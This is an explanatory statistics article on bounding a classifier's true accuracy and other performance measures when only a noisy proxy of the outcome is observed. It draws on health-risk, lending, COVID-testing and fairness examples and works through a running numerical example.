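# Bounding a classifier's true performance when only a noisy proxy of the outcome is observed

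## Why agreement with a proxy label is not accuracy

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will default and borrowers who will repay. To measure its accuracy, an evaluator compares its predictions with what happened. Often nobody has recorded what happened, so the evaluator uses a proxy, which is a recorded stand-in such as an arrest in place of an offence or a language model's label in place of a person's. The comparison then gives the rate at which the classifier agrees with the proxy, which may be higher or lower than its accuracy. If the evaluator knows something about the proxy's errors, they can still use the data to limit the true accuracy to a range, and economists and statisticians have worked out how to derive that range and estimate its ends.

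The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial risk scores to help select patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the 97th percentile of the score, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Costs could be similar despite this difference in health because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of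 conditions. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap closed, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

On the day the study appeared, New York's superintendent of financial services and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. The company's statement, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, and the study had never disputed that. The manufacturer had by then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients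 had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label from cost to an index combining health and cost cut the excess to 7,758.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers trained two models the same way, one to predict total cost and the other to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The cost model's group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the conditions model's group. But the cost model's group had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 14.8% for the conditions model's group. An evaluator with only cost data would therefore choose the cost model, even though diagnosis data would favor the conditions model.

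Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they had both cost and a count of chronic conditions. Even that count is a proxy for need, and they concede that health has no single precise measure. In other settings, the better measure is often missing. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) gives the example of hiring, where evaluators use an employer's past decisions as a proxy for whether an applicant would do well in the job. She also describes how Britain's welfare department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy for fraud, which does not separate honest mistakes from deceit. In medicine, a label may record who went untested rather than who was well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem alongside the use of cost as a proxy for need.

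### The measures, and a small example

Y* is the true outcome and Ỹ is the proxy outcome, each coded 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The covariates X are the information on file about a case. The classifier uses them to compute a score s(X) between 0 and 1, and it flags the case if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The prediction h(X) is 1 if the case is flagged and 0 otherwise. In the hospital example, the threshold was the 97th percentile of risk. Y* would be "has complex health needs" and Ỹ would be "has high costs", with a cutoff applied to each quantity to make it binary.

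Now take a classifier that flags 20% of cases. The proxy is positive in 70% of the flagged cases and in 10% of the unflagged ones. For 10,000 cases the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy positive | 1,400 | 800 | 2,200 |
| Proxy negative | 600 | 7,200 | 7,800 |
| All | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Four performance measures recur in this literature, all defined in terms of the true outcome Y*. The last column shows what each becomes when the evaluator replaces Y* with the proxy Ỹ.

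| Measure | Definition | Value with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases in which h(X) = Y* | 8,600 / 10,000 = 0.86 |
| True positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | Share of cases with Y* = 1 that the classifier flags | 1,400 / 2,200 = 0.636 |
| False positive rate (one minus specificity) | Share of cases with Y* = 0 that the classifier flags | 600 / 7,800 = 0.077 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases with Y* = 1 | 1,400 / 2,000 = 0.70 |

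Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, group performance measures by the cases they average over. Accuracy is a measure of overall performance because it averages over all cases, each contributing Y* if the classifier flagged it and 1 − Y* if it did not. Precision belongs in the same group because it averages over the flagged cases, which can be counted without Y*. The true positive rate is a measure of positive-class performance because it averages only over cases where Y* = 1. It is much harder to bound, since without Y* we don't know which cases those are or how many there are.

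### Apparent performance

The last column shows apparent performance, the term Obradović and Ziegler (2026) use in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* for a medical test's performance against an imperfect reference test. Test approval studies typically report apparent performance as a convenient substitute for true performance. The paper's main example is a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that recommended chest CT scans as a primary way to detect the disease in epidemic areas. The scans had an apparent sensitivity of 96.5%, measured against RT-PCR, a laboratory test. Some Dutch hospitals adopted CT screening, but later work found its diagnostic performance limited and advised against routine use.

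Only when a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the proxy's can we assume that a flawed proxy makes the classifier look slightly worse than it is. Measuring accuracy by agreement with the proxy counts shared mistakes as correct, and counts the classifier as wrong whenever it avoids one of the proxy's mistakes. If a proxy is right in about 94% of cases, a classifier that reproduces it exactly has an apparent accuracy of 1.00 and a true accuracy of 0.94. A classifier that is always right has an apparent accuracy of 0.94, so it ranks below the copy. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) observes that a conventional study can therefore never show a new test to be better than its reference, even when it is.

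A classifier is likely to share its proxy label's errors, because developers usually train it on the same kind of label that they later score it against. It can therefore learn whatever distorts the label, such as who gets treated or who gets searched. Coston warns that standard evaluation can then validate an algorithm that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its purpose.

### Sampling error and identification

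The evaluator doesn't know the true accuracy for two separate reasons. The first is sampling error. The 10,000 cases are a sample from a larger population, and another sample would have given slightly different counts. The usual 95% confidence interval around the apparent accuracy of 0.86 runs from about 0.853 to 0.867. With a million cases, it would run from about 0.859 to 0.861. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so collecting enough data can make it as small as the evaluator likes.

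A million cases pin down the apparent accuracy almost perfectly, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how far it is from the true accuracy, because each added case has a flag and a proxy but no true outcome. This is an identification problem. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes identification problems from sampling error by imagining that the sample grows without bound. Identification problems are the difficulties that would remain. He judges that they are often the dominant difficulty in empirical research, and he complains that researchers keep reporting exact estimates that rest on assumptions they could not defend. A standard error covers only sampling error, so a narrow interval around 0.86 is a precise estimate only of agreement with the proxy.

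A quantity is point-identified if the assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. It is partially identified if they would rule out some values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) formally defines this set as every value of the quantity that some data-generating process could yield while obeying the assumptions and matching the observed distribution. Researchers usually report the set's lower and upper ends, which are called sharp bounds because no valid bounds can be tighter.

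The width of the set of possible true accuracies depends on what one assumes. With no assumption about the proxy, Ỹ carries no information about Y*, and the true accuracy in the example could be anything from 0 to 1. If one assumes that the proxy is never wrong, the set contains only 0.86. Useful assumptions lie between these extremes. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) recommends starting with very weak assumptions and adding to them gradually, which at least shows the reader how much each assumption tightens the bounds.

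The apparent figure is not always a usable best guess, because it can lie outside the identified set, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* points out. If we change the example so that the proxy is never positive among unflagged cases but is still wrong about 5% of them, each of those errors must be a positive case that both the classifier and the proxy missed. The apparent true positive rate would then be 1, but the actual rate would be lower.

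The identified set can also be wide enough to matter for a decision. Obradović and Ziegler reanalyzed the CT data and found them consistent with a case where the scan doesn't help the doctor. The doctor might start with a single probability that the patient is ill and, whether the scan is positive or negative, end up with a range of probabilities that includes the original one. In that case, the scan would only have added uncertainty, despite its 96.5% figure.

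### What the proxy's error rates leave open

The running example needs one more ingredient, which is some knowledge of how often the proxy is right. The agreement rate γ(x) is the probability that Ỹ = Y* among cases with covariates x. Here the only covariate that matters is whether the classifier flagged the case. Suppose that an outside source puts the agreement rate at 90% among flagged cases and 95% among unflagged ones, and treat both numbers as exact. (Other kinds of assumption about a proxy are possible, and this one is not always easy to defend.) Together with the proxy rate μ̃(x), the probability that the proxy is positive given x, that is everything the evaluator has:

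| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Proxy rate μ̃ | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Agreement rate γ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True rate μ* | unknown | unknown |

The evaluator would need the true rate μ*(x), the probability that Y* = 1 given x, to apply the definitions properly.

The proxy is wrong about 200 of the 2,000 flagged cases and about 400 of the 8,000 unflagged ones. The agreement rates give the number of errors but not their direction. All 200 errors among the flagged cases might be among the 1,400 that the proxy marks positive, in which case 200 of the classifier's apparent successes are false alarms. Or they might all be among the 600 that the proxy marks negative, in which case 200 apparent false alarms are successes. Any mixture of the two is also possible, and the same applies to the 400 errors among the unflagged cases. All these arrangements produce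 the same table of counts and the same agreement rates, so more cases of this kind could not show which one is correct.

Moving the proxy's errors around can change the classifier's true accuracy, because it changes how many of the 10,000 predictions are right. It can also change the true positive rate, because it changes both the number of correctly flagged positives and the total number of positives. Reporting 0.86 as the accuracy and 0.636 as the true positive rate assumes that the proxy made no errors. The agreement rates rule that out, although errors in opposite directions could cancel and leave the true figures at those values. The task is to find the lowest and highest values that each measure can take over all the remaining arrangements of errors.

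## Choosing what to assume about the proxy

The running example took its agreement rates from an unspecified outside source. A real evaluator has to find such a source or make a different assumption. The assumptions they can defend depend mostly on which true outcomes someone has recorded. The table lists the main options, where "point" means the classifier's performance is point identified and "range" means it is partially identified.

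| True outcomes on record | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The draw was random | Point |
| Selected subset | Labelled and unlabelled cases with the same x have the same true rate | Point |
| Selected subset | They have the same agreement rate | Range |
| Selected subset | Their true rates differ by at most a factor Γ | Range |
| None | Agreement rate from an outside source | Range |
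| None | Known sensitivity and specificity of the proxy | Range |
| None | The same, with proxy errors independent of the classifier | Point |
| None | Errors in one direction only | Range, or a point if the agreement rate is also known |

### True outcomes for a random sample

Evaluation is easiest when the true outcome is known for a random sample of cases. The evaluator can then score the classifier on that sample without needing bounds, because the only error is sampling error, which shrinks with more labels. With 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy near 0.86 extends about 0.03 either way. The true positive rate is estimated only from the cases that are truly positive. If those are one in five, the sample has about 100 of them, and the interval around a rate of 0.7 extends about 0.09 either way.

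The proxy can still make the estimate more precise, because it covers every case. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta checks and corrects its proxies. One of the corrections, prediction-powered inference, suits this situation. If the classifier's accuracy in the 500 labelled cases is 0.89 against the truth and 0.85 against the proxy, the evaluator adds the difference of 0.04 to the apparent accuracy of 0.86 in all 10,000 cases and gets 0.90. The correction has sampling error, so it can make the estimate worse. Darmon and colleagues prove that it reduces the mean square error only when the proxy's bias exceeds the correction's standard error. In the running example, where the proxy is wrong in 6% of cases, the bias must exceed about 0.01 for the correction to help with 500 labels.

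The evidence for this option is the record of how the sample was drawn. The option fails if reviewers skip difficult cases or people refuse to take part. It also fails if the "true" label is another proxy, such as a hurried reviewer's opinion.

### True outcomes for a selected subset

More often, an earlier decision determined which true outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases them. Rambachan and colleagues write D = 1 for labelled cases and D = 0 for the rest, and π1(x) for the probability that a case with covariates x has a label. Their methods require π1(x) to be above zero for every x, so that the labelled subset includes some cases of every kind.

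The simplest assumption is that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same covariates have the same true outcome rate. The evaluator can then reweight the labelled cases to resemble the population and get a point estimate. But the covariates rarely include everything that affected the decision. For example, an applicant may turn down a loan because of a competing offer that isn't recorded in the bank's file.

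Rambachan and colleagues propose another assumption for evaluators who have a proxy for everyone. It allows the true rate to differ between the two groups and requires only that the proxy be right equally often in both:

P(Ỹ = Y* | D = 0, x) = P(Ỹ = Y* | D = 1, x)

The evaluator computes the right-hand side from the labelled cases and applies it to the others. A lender might do this using credit card default as a proxy for mortgage default. The result is a range because an agreement rate doesn't give the direction of the errors. Only the unlabelled cases widen the range, so if the lender knows the outcome for 40% of applicants of a given kind, all the uncertainty comes from the other 60%.

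The paper's main text gives a simplified version of these limits, which holds only if the proxy rate is no higher than the agreement rate and the two sum to at most 1. These conditions suit rare outcomes. The rates in the running example break the second condition (0.70 + 0.90 among flagged cases, 0.10 + 0.95 among the others), so an evaluator with such data would need the general version in the appendix.

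Equal agreement is plausible when the same process produced the proxy for everyone and whoever chose the cases to label couldn't see the proxy's mistakes. It fails if reviewers pick out cases where the proxy looks wrong, because the labelled cases will then have a lower agreement rate than the rest. Medical treatment can also break it, for example when a heart attack within a year is the proxy for a blocked artery. Doctors treat the blockages they find by testing, so a tested patient with a blockage is less likely to have a heart attack than an untested one. The proxy therefore misses a larger share of blockages among tested patients.

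Agreement also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a proxy catches 60% of truly positive cases and clears 98% of truly negative ones, in both the labelled and unlabelled groups. If half of the labelled cases are truly positive, the proxy is correct for about 79% of them. If a tenth of the unlabelled cases are truly positive, it is correct for about 94% of the unlabelled cases. A proxy with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups can therefore violate the assumption.

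An evaluator who has no usable proxy, or doesn't trust the one available, can directly limit how much outcomes differ between labelled and unlabelled cases. Rambachan and colleagues do this with a lower and an upper factor, both written Γ. At every x, the true rate among unlabelled cases must lie between the labelled rate times the lower factor and the labelled rate times the upper factor. Setting both factors to 1 restores the assumption that the two groups are alike, which gives a single value instead of a range.

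They applied this restriction to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which had led to a loan. They assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar funded ones. With Γ = 1, the credit score under evaluation had a mean square error (the average squared gap between score and outcome) of 0.143. With Γ = 2, the error could be from 0.138 to 0.182.

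The bank's data can't reveal Γ. It has to come from knowledge of the setting, such as what happened when a lender relaxed its standards for a while, and evaluators who lack such knowledge can only report results for several values. Because Γ is a ratio, it also behaves oddly at the extremes. If no labelled case of some kind was positive, every value of Γ implies that no unlabelled case of that kind is positive either. If the labelled rate is 0.6, an upper factor of 2 imposes no ceiling at all. (Where courts assign judges to defendants at random, the differences between strict and lenient judges offer another way to limit the outcomes, which the paper also covers.)

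### No true outcomes

An evaluator who has no true outcomes must learn about the proxy's errors from some other source. This situation is common in fairness research. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 benchmark datasets for testing whether classifiers are fair, and judged that 69% used a biased proxy as the label. In their method, the analyst chooses a level of bias, and the method computes how much that bias could change a fairness measure. They found that realistic levels of bias can make the range of possible values too wide to be informative.

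An agreement rate from a validation study is one kind of outside knowledge, and it gives a range for the classifier's true performance. The study's population has to resemble the evaluator's. A rate from a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill may not hold in a general practice where few are, even if the proxy works the same way in both.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid that problem because they describe the two kinds of error separately. Here they are the proxy's, not the classifier's, and give the shares of truly positive and truly negative cases that the proxy labels correctly. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Filip Obradović concedes that knowing them can look circular, since measuring a reference test's errors seems to require a better reference test, whose errors must be measured in turn. He responds that some statistical methods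 don't need a reference with known error rates, and that doctors learn about a test over time from autopsies, biopsies and responses to treatment.

Laboratory results also help, but they can overstate a test's accuracy. RT-PCR almost never misses the COVID-19 virus in samples that researchers prepare, yet it misses infected patients when the swab picks up no virus. If the evaluator can defend only a set of plausible values for sensitivity and specificity, they can calculate the classifier's range of possible performance for each pair and report every value that falls in at least one of these ranges.

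Sometimes a proxy can be wrong in only one direction. For example, if the welfare department that treats inaccurate claims as fraud finds every inaccuracy, it will miss no fraud, and its only errors will be false accusations. Knowing only the direction can still leave a wide range of possible accuracies. If the proxy in the running example can only miss positives, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.92. If the evaluator also knows the agreement rates, the accuracy can be calculated exactly. All 200 proxy errors among the flagged cases and all 400 among the others must be missed positives, so there are 1,600 flagged positives and 6,800 unflagged negatives, which gives an accuracy of 0.84.

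Obradović uses a one-direction assumption to reassess BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. He assumes that RT-PCR never gives a false positive and detects 90% of infections. In the final results of the study behind the test's emergency authorization, the antigen test missed 15.4% of the people with a positive RT-PCR result. It therefore caught 76.1% of all infected people (84.6% of the 90% that RT-PCR detected), plus any it caught among the 10% that RT-PCR missed. He estimates that the true false negative rate was between 20% and 23.9%, which is higher than the apparent 15.4%. RT-PCR false positives from contaminated samples would undermine the calculation.

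### Why known error rates may not be enough

Sensitivity and specificity are enough to recover how common the true outcome is. The proxy marks a case positive either because it caught a true positive or because it made a mistake about a true negative:

μ̃ = sensitivity × μ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − μ*)

Solving for the true rate gives the inversion formula:

μ* = (μ̃ − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

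The denominator has to be positive, which means the proxy must be more likely to mark a truly positive case as positive than a truly negative one. The answer also has to lie between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, and the sample is large, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

In the running example, the evaluator could assume a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 instead of the agreement rates. The proxy is positive in 22% of cases, so the true rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.20, or 2,000 positives in 10,000 cases. To find the true positive rate, the evaluator also needs to know how many of those 2,000 the classifier flagged. They could apply the formula to each group separately, which gives true rates of 0.765 among the flagged cases and 0.059 among the others. The classifier would then have flagged about 1,529 of the 2,000 positives. Its true positive rate would be 0.765 and its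 accuracy 0.906, both well above the apparent figures of 0.636 and 0.86.

That calculation also assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the classifier given the truth, so the sensitivity of 0.90 and the specificity of 0.95 must each hold among both flagged and unflagged cases. Without this assumption, the evaluator knows only that the proxy missed 200 positives and wrongly marked 400 negatives. If all 400 are among the flagged cases and all 200 among the unflagged, the classifier shares all the proxy's mistakes and has flagged only 1,000 of the 2,000 positives. If it shares none of them, it has flagged 1,600. The true positive rate could therefore be anything from 0.50 to 0.80.

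A classifier and a proxy tend to make the same mistakes when they share inputs. Suppose police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, and a classifier uses neighborhood to predict offending, with arrest as the proxy. Among people who committed no offense, those in the heavily patrolled areas are more likely to be both arrested and flagged. The proxy's specificity is then lower among flagged people than among the rest, so we can't use one specificity value for both groups. Medical tests have the same problem when they use the same swab. If an infected person's swab picked up no virus, RT-PCR and an antigen test will probably both miss the infection.

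Medical statisticians worked on this problem first. Gart and Buck showed in 1966 that known error rates give a single value, rather than a range, when the two tests err independently. Valenstein argued in 1990 that this independence assumption is often untenable, and that tests with highly correlated errors look better than they are. Econometricians studied faulty data more generally. In 1995, Horowitz and Manski derived sharp bounds for data in which up to a known share of observations may be wrong, without assuming anything about how the errors arise. If the proxy is known to agree with the true outcome 90% of the time, that share is 10%. Molinari's 2008 work on misclassified data let researchers restrict the probability of each kind of misclassification directly and derive what those restrictions imply for the quantity of interest.

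Obradović used partial identification to derive the smallest possible range for a medical test's sensitivity and specificity without restricting how its errors relate to the reference test's. He also formalized an intermediate assumption called the tendency to wrongly agree. Under this assumption, when the reference test is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to avoid it.

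One of his examples shows how much the assumption about dependence affects the estimate. The reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, each test is positive half of the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. If their errors are assumed to be independent, the inversion formula gives the new test a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1. With no assumption about dependence, its sensitivity could be anything from 0.8 to 1. If the tests tend to make the same errors on both sick and healthy people, it is between 0.8 and 0.9. Independence is therefore a poor default for a classifier trained on the proxy, because assuming it can produce the highest estimate in the possible range.

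### Checks to run first

Before choosing among these assumptions, an evaluator can check whether the classifier is predicting something it shouldn't. Coston proposes a falsification test that compares how well a classifier predicts acceptable proxies with how well it predicts an impermissible outcome, such as race. The evaluator first recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome on held-out cases. They then compute a loss for each case and outcome, which is larger the further the prediction is from what happened. With one acceptable proxy, a signed-rank test compares the two losses case by case. With several, the evaluator ranks the losses within each case and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than it would if the outcomes were shuffled at random.

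The null hypothesis is that the classifier predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as an acceptable one. The classifier passes if the evaluator can reject this hypothesis. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to models that predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. An ordinary logistic regression passed for gender, which it predicted worst of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students, against 25% expected by chance. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91% of students. A model trained to hide race also failed. Without the recalibration, both models would have passed.

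But recalibration doesn't make log losses comparable between outcomes with different base rates. In this dataset 93% of students are white. A score with no information, once recalibrated, would give every student a 93% chance of being white, and its log loss for the white students would be only 0.07. For above-median grades it would give every student a 50% chance, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look well predicted whatever the model had learned. The area under the ROC curve is better evidence because it doesn't depend on base rates. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and it was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about the logistic regression stands.

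She also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The acceptable proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests, so the score passed neither test. The age result may partly reflect base rates too, since people under 25 are a minority of the defendants and the area under the curve was slightly higher for re-arrest (0.702) than for age (0.690).

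A pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime because, as Coston points out, a model can pass while predicting a bad proxy if it predicts the impermissible outcome even worse than it predicts the proxy. The test doesn't estimate how often the proxy is wrong, so it can't supply an agreement rate or narrow a range.

Darmon and colleagues describe proxymate, an open-source package whose checks measure the proxy's errors, though most of these checks need true outcomes for some cases. They test whether the labelled cases resemble the population, whether the proxy matches the truth case by case, whether it gives the same averages, and whether its relationship to the truth is stable across settings such as past experiments. The last check is relevant to whether an error rate from one setting will hold in another, but the package treats its result as unreliable when there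 are fewer than five settings to compare.

Meta's attempt to measure scams on a messaging platform shows why it matters to check first whether the labelled cases represent the population. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, drawn from a queue that over-represented suspicious content. Meta altered the following figures for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes. Scams made up 31.9% of the reviewed accounts, but 3.0% after reweighting to match the whole platform. One candidate proxy agreed strongly with the experts in the raw sample but detected only 17.3% of scams after reweighting. Prediction-powered inference, applied to the raw sample as though it were random, would have put the prevalence at 10.7%. Meta rejected this proxy and two others.

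The 3.0% is uncertain as well. The weights varied so much that the estimate depended heavily on a few kinds of account, and reweighting assumes that reviewed and unreviewed accounts with the same covariates are equally likely to be scams. Comparing covariates can reveal recorded differences between the sample and the population, but it can't test this assumption because nobody has reviewed the unreviewed accounts. When reweighting fails, Darmon and colleagues recommend collecting labels for the missing kinds of case, limiting the claim to groups that the sample covers well, or reporting bounds.

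## Deriving bounds on accuracy

An evaluator who knows a proxy's agreement rate can use it to calculate a range for accuracy. They first find the lowest and highest possible true rates in each group of cases with the same covariates. Then they average over the groups, using the less favorable end of each group's range for the lower bound on accuracy and the more favorable end for the upper bound.

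### The true rate within a group

Each case in a group is truly positive or truly negative, and the proxy marks it positive or negative, so the group splits into four cells. The evaluator doesn't know the size of any cell but does know some of their sums. The two proxy-positive cells add up to the proxy rate μ̃, the two cells where the proxy is right add up to the agreement rate γ, and all four add up to 1. That leaves one unknown. If t is the share of the group that is truly positive and that the proxy also marks positive, the cells are:

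| | Y* = 1 | Y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ỹ = 1 | t | μ̃ − t |
| Ỹ = 0 | 1 − γ − μ̃ + t | γ − t |

The true rate is the sum of the Y* = 1 column:

μ* = 2t + 1 − γ − μ̃

No cell can be negative. The Y* = 0 column therefore keeps t at or below both μ̃ and γ, and the Y* = 1 column keeps it at or above both 0 and γ + μ̃ − 1. Inserting the smallest and largest t that satisfy these limits gives

|1 − γ − μ̃| ≤ μ* ≤ 1 − |γ − μ̃|

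Rambachan and colleagues prove this as Lemma C.4 in the appendix to their paper by solving a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the four cells and the weighted sum is the true rate. The limits on t are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how often two events can occur together when we know only how often each occurs. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* uses the same bounds, starting from a reference test's sensitivity and specificity.

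Among the 2,000 flagged cases in the running example, the proxy rate is 0.70 and the agreement rate is 0.90, so the true rate is between 0.60 and 0.80. These are the cells at each end:

| Flagged cases | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, proxy positive | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Truly negative, proxy positive | 200 | 0 |
| Truly positive, proxy negative | 0 | 200 |
| Truly negative, proxy negative | 600 | 400 |
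| True rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both columns have 1,400 proxy positives and 1,800 correct proxy labels. The evaluator knows nothing else about these cases and so cannot rule out either column, which means no valid bounds could be tighter. Values in between are also possible. For the unflagged cases, where the proxy rate is 0.10 and the agreement rate is 0.95, the same formula gives a true rate between 0.05 and 0.15.

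In both groups, the range is the proxy rate plus or minus the proxy's error rate. The absolute values matter only when the proxy's errors outnumber its positive labels or its negative ones. If the proxy marks 20 of 1,000 cases positive and mislabels 100, for example, at most 20 of those errors can be false alarms, so at least 80 must be missed positives. The true rate is then between 0.08 and 0.12, while the proxy rate is 0.02.

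That floor of 0.08 depends on knowing the error rate exactly. If an evaluator knows only that the proxy is wrong in at most 10% of cases, the proxy may have missed no positives, and the true rate could be anything from 0 to 0.12. The bounds in the running example stay the same even if 90% and 95% are only minimum agreement rates. The true rates still lie between 0.60 and 0.80 and between 0.05 and 0.15, because fewer errors would only keep each true rate closer to its proxy rate.

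Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, use a cap of this kind as one of several assumptions that an analyst can combine. They solve the linear program numerically, so the method also works for outcomes with more than two values, where a formula would be hard to derive by hand. One of their examples is a quantity scored from 0 to 5, which needs 36 cells instead of four. They bound its average by assuming, among other things, that at most 1% of the recorded scores are off by more than two points. If the constraints and the target are linear, the target can take every value between its minimum and maximum, so the bounds are sharp.

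Some assumptions don't fit this format. For example, if the evaluator assumes that the proxy and the classifier err independently given the truth, but doesn't know the proxy's error rates, the constraints contain products of unknowns. Optimizing over such constraints is hard in general. For these problems, Finkelstein and colleagues offer outer bounds, which are valid but may be wider than necessary.

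When the evaluator knows the true outcome for part of a group, the lemma applies only to the rest. Suppose 40% of the flagged cases are labeled, and 75% of those are truly positive. If the proxy rate and agreement rate among the other 60% are still 0.70 and 0.90, their true rate is between 0.60 and 0.80. The true rate for all flagged cases is then between 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.66 and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.78.

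### The simpler formula and its conditions

The main text of Rambachan and colleagues' paper gives the bounds without absolute values, as 1 − γ − μ̃ and 1 − γ + μ̃. With an agreement rate of 0.9 and a proxy rate of 0.2, the lower bound is −0.1, which is impossible for a probability. The sharp lower bound is 0.1, and the upper bound is 0.3 with or without the absolute values.

The lower end is wrong because these rates violate the condition γ + μ̃ ≤ 1, which requires that the share of cases the proxy marks positive not exceed the share it gets wrong. The proxies in two earlier studies, one of lending and one of medical testing, reportedly satisfy this condition on average. But the formula applies separately at each x, and a proxy that satisfies the condition on average can still violate it at many values of x.

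If the condition fails, the bounds are too wide but still valid, since a negative lower end is below the true rate. Replacing a negative lower end with zero doesn't recover the sharp bound. In the running example, the simpler formula gives lower ends of −0.60 for flagged cases and −0.05 for the others. Setting both to zero gives an accuracy between 0.68 and 0.96. The sharp bounds on the true rates give a range at most half as wide.

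### From true rates to accuracy

Each case counts toward accuracy as Y* if it is flagged and as 1 − Y* if it is not, which we can write as one expression:

accuracy = E[(1 − h(X)) + (2h(X) − 1)Y*]

E denotes the population average. Among cases with the same covariates x, the average of Y* is the true rate μ*(x), so the evaluator can replace Y* with the bounds on that rate.

A higher true rate among flagged cases raises accuracy, and a higher true rate among unflagged cases lowers it. The lowest accuracy therefore combines the lowest true rate among flagged cases with the highest among the others:

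| | Share of cases | True rate at lowest accuracy | True rate at highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Not flagged | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | | 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.92 |

So the classifier's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.92, which is its apparent accuracy of 0.86 plus or minus 0.06. The extremes occur when all 600 of the proxy's errors count against the classifier or all count in its favor.

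An evaluator who instead knows the proxy's overall sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) gets the same range. Those rates also imply 600 proxy errors, which could all fall where the classifier agrees with the proxy or all where it disagrees. The two kinds of knowledge don't always give the same range, but here accuracy depends only on how many of the proxy's errors the classifier shares.

### Other measures of overall performance

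Accuracy is one case of a general form that Rambachan and colleagues use for every measure of overall performance:

performance = E[β0(X) + β1(X)Y*]

The evaluator chooses the functions β0 and β1, which can depend on the covariates and the score but not on the true outcome. For mean square error, they come from expanding (s − Y*)² into s² − 2sY* + Y*². Because Y* is 0 or 1, Y*² equals Y*, so the expression simplifies to s² + (1 − 2s)Y*.

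| Measure | β0 | β1 | Where β1 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − h | 2h − 1 | Flagged cases |
| Precision | 0 | h divided by the share of cases flagged | Flagged cases |
| Mean square error | s² | 1 − 2s | Cases with scores below 0.5 |
| Calibration (true rate among cases with scores in a chosen band) | 0 | 1 divided by the share of cases in the band, and 0 outside it | Cases in the band |

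The evaluator computes the upper bound on the measure by inserting the upper true rate where β1 is positive and the lower true rate where it is negative, and does the reverse for the lower bound. The paper proves this rule as part of its Lemma 2.1.

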